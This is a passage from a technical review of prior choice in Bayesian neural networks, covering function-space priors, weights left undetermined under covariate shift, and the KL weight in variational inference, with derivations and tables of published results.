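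$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{2}{l^2}\sin^2\frac{\pi(x-x')}{p}\right)$$

Two inputs one period $p$ apart have a correlation of 1.

| Prior | Log marginal likelihood | Test squared error | Uncertainty outside the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | −27.6 | 0.029 | Rises to the prior level |
| Periodic | −23.5 | 0.014 | Stays as low as inside |

The periodic prior has the higher marginal likelihood, a common criterion for comparing priors. The log marginal likelihoods differ by 4.1, so the data are about 58 times as probable under this prior. Its average test error is also half as large, although the reported ranges for the two errors overlap. But because the function repeats with period $p$, an observation at $x$ also determines the value at $x + p$, $x + 2p$ and so on. The uncertainty is therefore no higher at an input of 1,000 than within the data.

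D'Angelo and Henning argue that generalisation and out-of-distribution detection generally place conflicting demands on the prior. Generalisation benefits from a prior that concentrates on a narrow set of suitable functions, while high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs requires varied functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. They support the claim about generalisation with a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on expected error that grows with the difference between posterior and prior. The bound was lower for the periodic prior.

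The periodic prior is better if the sine wave continues outside the data, because its confident predictions there are correct. If the pattern stops, its predictions stay confident but are wrong. In classification, however, any confident prediction is wrong when the input belongs to a class absent from the training data.

A designer can sometimes reduce the conflict by multiplying the periodic kernel by an RBF kernel, which lets the pattern drift slowly. With a length scale of 20 and a period of $2\pi$, inputs one period apart have a correlation of 0.95, so the model still learns from the repetition. At ten periods the correlation is below 0.01, and the predictions become uncertain again. The designer has to guess how far the pattern extends, which the training data may not reveal.

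### Setting the prior on functions

It is easier to say that a function should be smooth or periodic than to choose the variance of a hidden weight. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, therefore start from a Gaussian process and adjust the weight prior to imitate it. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, called the measurement set.
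2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process and from the BNN's prior, and evaluate both at these inputs.
3. Train a small auxiliary network to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of functions. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the values in one set to turn it into the other.
4. Change the parameters of the weight prior to reduce this distance.

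The simplest version adjusts one variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer. A hierarchical version makes these variances random, which gives the prior on the weights heavier tails. Neither version uses the training labels. Once the prior is set, posterior sampling proceeds as usual.

On a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data, standard priors made the network overconfident in the gap, while the adjusted priors kept the target process's uncertainty there. Tran and colleagues then compared the priors on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Each cell gives accuracy and NLL.

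| Weight prior | LeNet-5 | PreResNet-20 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed normal | 74.7%, 0.748 | 85.3%, 0.498 | 81.5%, 0.581 |
| Normal, matched to Gaussian process | 75.2%, 0.736 | 86.9%, 0.429 | 83.3%, 0.518 |
| Fixed hierarchical | 75.2%, 0.721 | 87.3%, 0.409 | 86.0%, 0.435 |
| Hierarchical, matched to Gaussian process | 76.5%, 0.695 | 88.2%, 0.381 | 87.0%, 0.413 |

Matching improved both kinds of prior on all three networks. However, making the variances random without matching reduced NLL more than matching the normal prior did. Matching the hierarchical prior then added about one percentage point of accuracy. So the gain over the fixed normal prior comes partly from a more flexible weight prior and partly from the Gaussian process. These networks already divided each layer's sum by the square root of its width, so the baseline was not an unscaled prior like the one in D'Angelo and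 Henning's first example.

To test OOD detection, Tran and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and ran it on notMNIST, which contains images of other characters. The matched priors gave more uncertain predictions on these characters than the fixed priors did. A deep ensemble and a cold posterior were overconfident. The plots show the entropies for each dataset separately, so they do not directly measure how well one threshold would separate digits from other characters.

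Matsubara, Oates and Briol (2020), in *The Ridgelet Prior*, construct the weight prior with a formula instead of an optimisation. They first draw the input weights and biases from normal distributions. The ridgelet transform then gives a linear rule for converting a function's values on a grid into output weights that approximately reproduce the function. Applying this rule to draws from a Gaussian process gives output weights with a joint normal distribution. These weights are correlated, unlike those under the usual independent priors, and the correlations encode smoothness or periodicity.

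Matsubara and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any sufficiently smooth Gaussian process this way on a bounded set of inputs. The guarantee holds for finite networks, but the required sizes can be large. In an example with one input, about 3,000 hidden units made the sampled functions almost indistinguishable from those of the target process. One part of the error bound shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, where $D$ is the number of grid points and $d$ the number of inputs. Halving that part requires twice as many grid points with one input and 1,024 times as many with ten.

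They also trained a network of 500 hidden units on 43 months of carbon dioxide measurements from Hawaii and used it to predict up to 23 months ahead. The network's predictions were closer to those of a periodic Gaussian process with the ridgelet prior than with an independent normal prior. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept.

### The choice of inputs

Both methods control the prior only on chosen inputs. D'Angelo and Henning drew functions from a ridgelet prior with 3,000 hidden units to show that it matches the target process only inside the chosen region. They compare choosing this region to training on OOD examples, since the designer must know in advance where unfamiliar inputs might lie. In Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the measurement set contained only training images, so the matching did not directly constrain the prior on other kinds of images.

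Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, provide direct evidence that this choice matters. Their method adds a penalty to the training loss for functions that are improbable under a Gaussian process. It evaluates the penalty at a set of context inputs $C$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(f(C)-\mu(C)\bigr)^{\top} K(C,C)^{-1}\bigl(f(C)-\mu(C)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the process and $K(C,C)$ contains the kernel value for each pair of context inputs. After training, the method uses a Laplace approximation (unrelated to the Laplace prior), which fits a normal distribution around the final weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss.

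Cinquin and colleagues tested both uniformly random values and images of handwritten Japanese characters from the KMNIST dataset as context inputs. OOD accuracy is the share of images that a single uncertainty threshold correctly classifies as familiar or unfamiliar.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy | ECE | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Function prior, KMNIST context | 0.989 | 0.002 | 0.977 |
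| | Function prior, random context | 0.989 | 0.002 | 0.895 |
| | Normal weight prior | 0.989 | 0.013 | 0.907 |
| FashionMNIST | Function prior, KMNIST context | 0.909 | 0.018 | 0.994 |
| | Function prior, random context | 0.909 | 0.020 | 0.797 |
| | Normal weight prior | 0.897 | 0.014 | 0.801 |

On FashionMNIST, replacing random context inputs with realistic images of something other than the training classes raised OOD accuracy from 0.797 to 0.994. Classification accuracy stayed the same and ECE barely changed. With random context inputs, the function prior was no better at detection than an ordinary normal weight prior, so the large improvement depended on the realistic images. Cinquin and colleagues point out that the method does not require context images to be marked as familiar or unfamiliar, so unlabelled images are enough.

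Inputs are easier to choose in scientific problems with few dimensions and a known structure. In predicting carbon dioxide levels, the same method with a suitable periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 28.3 for a normal weight prior, even though both networks received periodic input features.

### Recent work on function-space inference

Variational inference with a function prior has a more basic problem. Its objective penalizes moving away from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, explain that this penalty is infinite for most Gaussian process priors because a network with finitely many weights can vary its function in only finitely many independent ways, while the Gaussian process varies in infinitely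 many.

The problem appears even in a single direction. If the prior has variance 1 and the approximation has variance $\varepsilon$, with equal means, the KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\varepsilon - 1 - \ln\varepsilon)$. This is 1.8 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 6.4 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and infinite for $\varepsilon = 0$. Cinquin and Bamler use a regularised divergence that adds a small constant to both variances. With a constant of 0.1, the regularised divergence is only 0.74 at $\varepsilon = 0$.

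*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) avoids the infinite penalty by using only function priors that come from a weight prior on the same architecture. Cinquin and Bamler object that the designer then still has to choose a weight prior, a choice that function priors were supposed to make unnecessary.

Another approach changes the network so that it can match the target process more easily. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) trained the activation functions as well as the weight prior. They found that a network with one wide hidden layer could then reproduce complicated function priors. This gives the designer more control over the prior, but the designer must still decide which functions should be probable on unfamiliar inputs.

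Several recent methods still define their priors at a finite set of inputs. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) specifies its prior as a joint distribution over function values at a measurement set. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) includes a method that puts the prior on a network's outputs at selected points and needs no weight prior. Selecting points suits physics problems, where the region of interest is usually known. It is harder for a photo classifier that may be given a photo of any object.

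Other work focuses on approximating the posterior. *Near-Optimal Approximations for Bayesian Inference in Function Space* (2025) approximates it directly as a distribution over functions, under a Gaussian prior. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) notes that the density of a flexible function prior is rarely tractable, and treats the flexibility of the approximate posterior as a central design choice. But a more accurate posterior does not necessarily improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. In the sine-wave example, the posterior was exact, yet under the periodic prior its uncertainty still did not increase outside the data.

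## Weights that the training data leave undetermined

Some pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black (zero) in every training example, so the weights attached to them never affect a prediction during training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that these weights keep their prior distribution and can make a BNN much less accurate when the pixels are nonzero at test time. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same, as when noise covers a photograph of a cat.

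### Inputs that are always zero

Suppose that input $x_i$ is zero in every training example. The likelihood then does not depend on $w_{ij}$, the weight from this input to hidden unit $j$. If the prior on $w_{ij}$ is independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w_{ij} \mid D) = p(w_{ij}).$$

This holds for a prior of any shape and for any amount of training data.

Training a single network with weight decay instead leaves the weight near zero, because the penalty pulls it towards zero and the data loss does not pull it back. Zero is the posterior mode under a normal, Laplace or Cauchy prior. A uniform prior has no peak, so the weight would stay where it started. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, because their starting weights were small.

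Suppose that a network has 100 such inputs and that each changes to 0.1 at test time, perhaps because a scanner turns black borders dark grey. Each hidden unit then receives an extra signal of $0.1\sum_i w_{ij}$. If the weights have a prior standard deviation of $\sigma$, this signal has a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} \times \sigma = \sigma$. The last column shows the average output, over posterior samples, of a ReLU that would normally output zero because its other inputs add up to −0.5.

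| Prior | Standard deviation of the added signal | Average output of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Cauchy, cut off at 5 | 1.62 | 0.43 |
| Uniform | 2.89 | 0.92 |

These figures are derived from the priors, not measured on trained networks. They show why averaging over posterior samples does not remove the noise. The added signal lifts the unit above zero in some samples and pushes it further below zero in others, where its output is zero anyway, so the errors do not cancel. In Bayesian linear regression with a prior centred on zero, they would cancel, and the shift would affect only the uncertainty of the prediction, not its average.

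By the central limit theorem, the priors' tails matter here mainly through their effect on the standard deviation. For a layer with 784 inputs, He's rule would reduce the standard deviation of the added noise to 0.05. However, a narrower prior also shrinks the weights on useful inputs, so the noise may remain just as large relative to the signal from those inputs.

### Inputs that vary together or hardly vary

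Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same problem arises with any fixed linear relationship between inputs, so removing pixels that are always black may not eliminate it. For example, if two inputs are always equal, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$. Under independent normal priors, the difference $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its prior distribution, but the two weights are equal at the posterior mode. If the inputs are 1.2 and 0.8 at test time instead of both being 1, the signal changes by $0.2(w_1 - w_2)$. This change is zero at the posterior mode, but it has a standard deviation of 0.28 across posterior samples if each weight has an N(0, 1) prior.

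The proof depends on the normal prior, and with other priors even a single fitted network may react to the change. If the data fix $w_1 + w_2$ at 4, the Laplace prior has the same density for every split into two non-negative weights, so it does not favour equal weights. The Cauchy density is highest when the weights are 3.73 and 0.27, and with those weights the signal changes by 0.69.

The data only partly determine the weight of an input that varies slightly. In a linear regression with 1,000 examples, a noise variance of 1, N(0, 1) priors on the weights and uncorrelated inputs centred on zero, the posterior variance of a weight is $1/(1 + 1000v)$, where $v$ is the variance of its input. The weight's posterior standard deviation is 0.03 if the input's standard deviation is 1, 0.30 if it is 0.1, and 0.95 if it is 0.01, which is almost as large as the prior standard deviation of 1.

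Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images vary most and least. Along the low-variance directions, the first-layer weights in HMC samples followed their prior distribution almost exactly, while those of a single fitted network were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of lowest variance hurt the BNN but barely affected the fitted network. The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions of highest variance.

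In a convolutional network, no weight belongs to one black pixel, so whether the training data determine the weights depends on whether the pixels within small image patches have a fixed relationship to each other. Moving a digit sideways produces the same kinds of patches, and convolutional BNNs handled this well, but random noise breaks these relationships.

Very small datasets leave many directions undetermined even without corruption. Fifty images can vary in at most 49 directions, so they are constant along at least 735 of the 784 directions in an MNIST image. With 50 training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for a single fitted network. With 100 images the accuracies were 65.4% and 74.3%, and with 1,000 they were almost equal, at 90.3% and 90.2%.

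A weight that keeps its prior distribution can be harmful when changing it alters the network's output on new inputs but not on the training data. Kobialka and colleagues used a local normal approximation to show that the posterior has the prior's variance along directions in weight space where the likelihood is flat. They found more of these directions in larger networks. Some are harmless because they only raise one hidden unit's contribution and lower its duplicate's by the same amount, which leaves the output unchanged for every input.

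### Accuracy on corrupted images

To measure the effect on accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on clean MNIST digits and tested it on corrupted ones.

| Test images | Single fitted network | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
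| Changed size | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Outlines only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

Gaussian noise lowered HMC's accuracy by 55 percentage points and the single fitted network's by 28. Variational inference was more robust to noise than HMC, probably because its approximation is too simple to reproduce the problem fully. It gives each weight an independent normal distribution, so it cannot make only the difference between two weights uncertain, but it can still match the prior of a weight on a pixel that is always black.

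*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* had already found a similar weakness in ResNet-20. The table compares accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with average accuracy on images altered by 16 kinds of corruption, each at five intensities.

| Method | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Single network trained with SGD | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% |
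| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |

HMC was the most accurate method on clean images but lost its advantage over a single network on corrupted ones. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network. A deep ensemble avoids this problem because it averages fitted networks, each of which has small weights in the directions that the training data leave undetermined. Langevin dynamics did best on corrupted images even though it samples the posterior less exactly than HMC, so robustness to corruption is not evidence of an accurate posterior.

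In a smaller test with noisy MNIST digits, changing the scale of the normal prior did not close the gap between HMC and SGD, but a cold posterior with $T = 0.001$ did. The derivation above suggests that cooling worked because it multiplies the variance of an undetermined weight by $T$, which reduces the weight's standard deviation to about 1/32 of the prior's. Cooling was less successful in the wider tests by Izmailov and colleagues. A temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt accuracy on brightened and striped digits, and made little difference on average.

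Undetermined weights do not make HMC worse under every kind of shift. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) left whole regions of a function out of training, and in those regions HMC with ReLUs kept its accuracy better than the other methods. More varied posterior samples can also accompany greater robustness. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a product of matrices so that the sampler explores more widely, and reports better results on image classification, including robustness tests.

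### Heavier tails did not solve the problem

Izmailov and colleagues also tried Laplace and Student-t priors at several scales on MNIST. Under Gaussian noise, the Laplace prior did about as badly as the normal prior. With it, a convolutional BNN's accuracy fell to chance on brightened and foggy digits, while a deep ensemble's stayed above 90%. Student-t priors matched or beat the single fitted network on rotated, shifted and resized digits but did much worse under noise, brightness and fog. A third family, which can have heavier or lighter tails than the normal, did not eliminate the BNN's disadvantage either.

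This failure follows from the derivation, since an undetermined weight keeps its prior distribution regardless of the shape of the tails. These experiments did not include the uniform or Cauchy priors, but the same derivation applies to both. The horseshoe could be an exception because its weights share a global scale and so are not independent. If the training data make a small global scale more probable, the undetermined weights shrink too.

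### A prior that follows the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior called EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It gives the first-layer weights little variance in directions where the training inputs vary little:

$$w^{(1)} \sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps every prior variance above zero. The prior variance along a direction with input variance $v$ is $\alpha v + \epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon = 0.0001$ in the example with 100 black pixels would reduce the standard deviation of the added signal from 1 to 0.01. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches.

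EmpCov improved accuracy on most corruptions for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, making the BNNs competitive with deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10, the BNN with EmpCov was the only BNN variant that consistently matched deep ensembles on NLL and ECE. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with black or white.

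In that last network, EmpCov helped little with brightness or fog, which shift the average pixel value of the image. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. For a 5 × 5 filter drawn from a normal prior with standard deviation 0.1, this sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness corruption moves the average pixel by 1.44 standard deviations, which typically shifts the output by 0.72. A second prior, which pulls the sum of each filter's weights towards zero, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but did not help with Gaussian noise.

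EmpCov assumes that the directions with the most variation are the useful ones. To test a case where this is false, Izmailov and colleagues added ten pixels that revealed the label to each MNIST training image, then removed this clue at test time. These pixels varied a lot in training, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. In a fully connected network, accuracy was 87.0% with EmpCov and 90.8% with the ordinary normal prior.

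Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, point out that the Zellner g-prior, an older prior from statistics, does the opposite of EmpCov by giving larger weights to low-variance directions. This makes sense if the useful inputs have very different scales. They also show that EmpCov is equivalent to multiplying the inputs by the square root of their covariance matrix and using an ordinary normal prior. If the inputs are uncorrelated, an input with a standard deviation of 0.01 is multiplied by 0.01.

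Their own method, ShiftMatch, leaves the prior unchanged and instead adjusts the features of a batch of test images in every layer, so that their mean and covariance match those of the training data. They applied it to the HMC samples from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* without retraining. At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10, it improved the BNN's performance by 24.6% and a deep ensemble's by 12.4%, and the corrected BNN beat an ordinary deep ensemble. The samples therefore contained enough information to recognise many of the corrupted images. However, ShiftMatch needs a batch of images with similar corruption, whereas EmpCov works on a single image.

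Another approach trains the network to tolerate random disturbances. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) represents uncertainty in the hidden nodes by multiplying their values by random factors. These factors act like simulated corruptions, and the network has to fit the training data despite them. More varied factors protect it against a wider range of real corruptions.

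### Recognising an image or flagging it

The random weights that harm accuracy on corrupted images can help a network detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the 100 border pixels are lit in two images, a handwritten 7 on a grey background and a letter, which belongs to no training class. The signal from these pixels differs between posterior samples, so the samples may disagree about both images. The lower confidence that results helps flag the letter as unfamiliar, but it is unhelpful for the 7, which is still easy to read.

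Izmailov and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough shift makes each posterior sample assign a label that doesn't depend on the rest of the image. A confidence threshold then rejects the image only if those labels differ enough between samples.

The results in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* fit this trade-off. Compared with a deep ensemble, HMC was slightly better at detecting both sets of OOD images but six percentage points less accurate on corrupted images. With results for only one prior, we cannot tell whether the undetermined weights caused the better detection.

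EmpCov could make OOD detection worse. It puts almost no weight on the border pixels, so the network would have to identify the letter as unfamiliar from the remaining pixels. Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, NLL and ECE under this prior but not OOD detection, so the size of any loss is unknown. ShiftMatch carries a similar risk, because adjusting a batch of unfamiliar objects to resemble the training data could hide what makes them unusual.

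However, Izmailov and colleagues argue that robustness and detection need not conflict, since deep ensembles improve on single networks at both. They add that a good uncertainty estimate should not be very high for an image that is slightly unusual but clearly recognisable. At high levels of corruption, their BNNs were also poorly calibrated as well as cautious, with much worse NLL and ECE than deep ensembles. On the most severe impulse noise and pixelation, they were worse than a single network on these measures. A designer could avoid relying on random weights by using EmpCov for classification and a separate detector for unusual inputs, such as one that measures variation along the low-variance directions.

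*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) instead lets the prior depend on the test input. The prior for given weights includes, as a factor, the probability that the network assigns to each possible label. With two classes, weights that give the test input probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 gain a factor of 0.25, while weights that give it 0.99 and 0.01 gain a factor of only 0.0099, so the first become about 25 times more probable relative to the second. Training labels can outweigh this preference for even probabilities on familiar inputs, but they have less influence on inputs unlike the training data.

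On photographs with two kinds of blur or altered contrast, this method was more accurate than three others that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. But a tenth of the training images were already corrupted, so the data provided some information about the directions that corruption affects. Slavutsky and Blei did not compare their method with EmpCov or test it on unseen classes.

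## How strongly the prior counts in variational networks

In variational inference, the prior enters the training objective as a penalty on the difference between the prior and $q$, the simple distribution that approximates the posterior. The penalty's influence depends on its weight in the objective, the amount of data and the size of the network. Recent studies have reached different conclusions about how strong this influence is.

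### The penalty for leaving the prior

Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr] + \beta\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term is small when networks drawn from $q$ fit the data well. The second is the KL divergence from the prior $p$, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the minimum is the allowed distribution closest to the true posterior, as measured by KL divergence. For one weight with $q = N(\mu, \sigma^2)$ and a prior $N(0, \sigma_p^2)$, the divergence is

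$$\log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Starting from $q = p$, moving the mean of $q$ to 1 increases the KL divergence by 0.5 under an N(0, 1) prior and by 50 under a prior with standard deviation 0.1.

The first term of the objective adds up a contribution from every training example, but the penalty appears only once. Suppose each of $N$ examples measures a weight directly with a noise variance of 1, and the measurements average 1. The best $q$ then has

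$$\mu = \frac{N}{N + \beta/\sigma_p^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N/\beta + 1/\sigma_p^2}.$$

The table uses $\beta = 1$.

| Examples | Mean and SD of $q$, prior SD 1 | Penalty per example, prior SD 1 | Mean and SD of $q$, prior SD 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91, 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09, 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.99, 0.10 | 0.023 | 0.50, 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.999, 0.032 | 0.0035 | 0.91, 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 1.000, 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.99, 0.010 |

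With 10 examples, the narrow prior shrinks the estimate by 91% and the wide prior shrinks it by 9%, but with 10,000 examples the two priors give almost the same estimate.

Changing $\beta$ has the same effect as changing the number of examples. With $\beta = 10$, 1,000 examples count as 100, and with $\beta = 0.1$ they count as 10,000. Unlike a cold posterior, a small $\beta$ leaves the prior unchanged.

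As in the exact posterior, a weight that the data do not inform keeps its prior distribution, here for any positive $\beta$.

### When the network outgrows the data

Each additional weight adds its own penalty, so in a very wide network the prior can overwhelm the data. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a fixed dataset, the predictions of the best variational fit approach those of the prior as the layers widen. The proof covers regression with N(0, 1) priors, a variational approximation that gives each weight an independent normal distribution, and activation functions such as tanh that satisfy $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$.

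The earlier linear network with one input and $M$ hidden nodes illustrates the reason, here with its output divided by $\sqrt{M}$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{1,m}\,w_{2,m}\,x$$

If $q$ treats the weights as independent, the average slope is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_m \mu_{1,m}\mu_{2,m}$. Shifting the means to give an average slope of 1 adds at least $\sqrt{M}$ to the KL divergence, which is 10 for 100 nodes and 100 for 10,000 nodes. The possible improvement in fit does not grow with $M$, so at some width the added divergence outweighs it. The exact posterior avoids this penalty, as before, by slightly correlating the two weights of each node and leaving their means at zero.

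Coker and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on two data points, with targets of −1 and 1. With more than 1,000 hidden nodes, the average prediction stayed within about 0.01 of the prior's average of zero. The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks, and the researchers constructed a dataset that a very wide ReLU network does learn. However, their ReLU networks also fit worse as they got wider on every dataset in their comparison.

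Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* that, as the number of nodes in a two-layer network grows, the data fit and the KL penalty stay in balance only if the penalty is rescaled according to the ratio of observations to nodes. A value of $\beta$ that works in a small network may therefore be far too large in a wide one.

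### Does a larger β improve OOD detection?

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, state that a larger $\beta$ generally improves OOD detection. They argue that a very small $\beta$ lets the posterior shrink until all the sampled networks agree, so mutual information falls towards zero for every input. A larger $\beta$ preserves some disagreement but usually lowers accuracy. They are less consistent about calibration, suggesting both that a larger $\beta$ can improve it and that a larger $\beta$ can worsen general performance on familiar data.

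Toure and Stephens published no table of results for different values of $\beta$. They show $\beta$ only as the colour of points in plots for an air-quality task, where the networks also differ in rank, which they mainly studied. They write each weight matrix as a product, $W = AB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have only $r$ columns each. Independent normal distributions over the entries of $A$ and $B$ then produce correlated weights in $W$, with far fewer values to train.

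The plotted trade-off between OOD detection and calibration therefore comes mainly from varying the rank. On hospital records, higher ranks generally improved detection and worsened calibration. The chosen rank of 15 had an AUROC of about 0.72, an NLL of 0.33 and an ECE of 0.12 in short trial runs.

The final results compare this low-rank method with ordinary variational inference and a deep ensemble:

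| Task and OOD inputs | Measure | Ordinary variational | Low-rank | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care; newborns | OOD AUROC | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| | NLL | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| Air quality in Beijing; Guangzhou | OOD AUROC | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| | ECE | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.317 |
| Sentiment of film reviews; news articles | OOD AUROC | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |
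| | NLL | 0.552 | 0.527 | 0.434 |

Choosing between the two variational methods involves a clear trade-off only on the hospital data. On the air-quality data, the low-rank network detected OOD inputs much better with almost the same ECE, and on the film reviews it was better on both measures.

The two methods also differ in their prior on the weights. Both use a mixture of N(0, 1) and a very narrow normal, and the mixture has a variance of about 0.5, but the low-rank method applies it to the entries of $A$ and $B$ instead of directly to the weights in $W$. Each weight in $W$ is then a sum of 15 products, with a prior variance of about $15 \times 0.5^2 = 3.75$. This wider prior could explain some of the difference in the hospital results.

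The values of $\beta$ are hard to compare between studies because they depend on how the code scales the data loss. For the hospital data, Toure and Stephens multiplied the KL term by 0.5 divided by the number of batches. This corresponds to $\beta = 0.5$ in the objective above if the code sums the loss over the 64 patients in a batch, and to $\beta = 32$ if it averages the loss.

In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, Koermer and Klein (2025) varied $\beta$ systematically, though only for regression and without OOD inputs. They trained tanh networks with one hidden layer on two synthetic datasets, using 750 combinations of settings for each. $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 10 and the prior standard deviation from 0.32 to 3.2. They also varied the prior mean, learning rate, number of hidden nodes and other training settings.

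On average, a smaller $\beta$ improved the predictions and the uncertainty intervals on both datasets. This is consistent with the advice of Toure and Stephens, because a network can need a small $\beta$ to fit familiar data and a larger one to stay uncertain on unfamiliar data.

Koermer and Klein also estimated how much of the variation in results each setting explained, first alone and then including its interactions with other settings. The table gives each setting's share of the variation in the quality of the uncertainty intervals.

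| Setting | One input: alone | One input: with interactions | Two inputs: alone | Two inputs: with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 4% | 29% | 1% | 18% |
| Prior standard deviation | 3% | 47% | 4% | 40% |
| Learning rate | 19% | 74% | 12% | 76% |

The prior's width explained little of the variation in results by itself but a lot in combination with other settings. An experiment that varies the prior at a single learning rate could therefore find a large effect or almost none, depending on that learning rate. The best width was near 1 for one dataset and near the minimum of 0.32 for the other.

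### A prior width that hardly mattered

In *Know What You Don't Flow*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that prior width had almost no effect in a toy problem from particle physics. They used a normalizing flow, a network that turns simple random numbers into realistic samples and gives the probability density of each sample. The Bayesian version learns a distribution over its weights, so it gives an uncertainty for each density. The true density was a ramp on the unit square, $p(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1$.

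They used a normal prior centred on zero and varied its standard deviation from 0.01 to 1,000. The learned uncertainty stayed roughly constant across this range. A weakened KL penalty does not explain the result, because their objective averages the data loss and divides the KL term by the number of training examples, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

The formula for the divergence shows why widening an already wide prior barely changes training. Raising $\sigma_p$ from 10 to 1,000 adds $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the penalty for every weight, but this amount is the same for every $q$, so it does not affect training. The terms that depend on both $q$ and $\sigma_p$ are already close to zero.

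The result for the narrowest prior probably depends on the amount of data. The toy setup lists 300,000 training examples for a network with 21,430 trainable parameters. If each example informed a weight as much as in the one-weight calculation, even a prior with a standard deviation of 0.01 would shrink the estimate by only 3%. With 1,000 examples, the same prior would shrink the estimate by 91%.

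In a separate test, Butter and colleagues varied the training set size $N$ from 125 to 512,000 examples. The learned uncertainty fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as expected for uncertainty caused by limited data.

They also trained two larger networks on simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. With few training events, the network with 6.4 million parameters learned a larger uncertainty than the one with 1.3 million. They attribute this to weights that the data barely constrain, whose distributions widen to match the prior. With about 100,000 events or more, the two networks behaved almost identically. The prior's width could therefore matter in the large network when data are scarce, but they varied the width only in the toy problem.

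### OOD detection with at most 5,000 images

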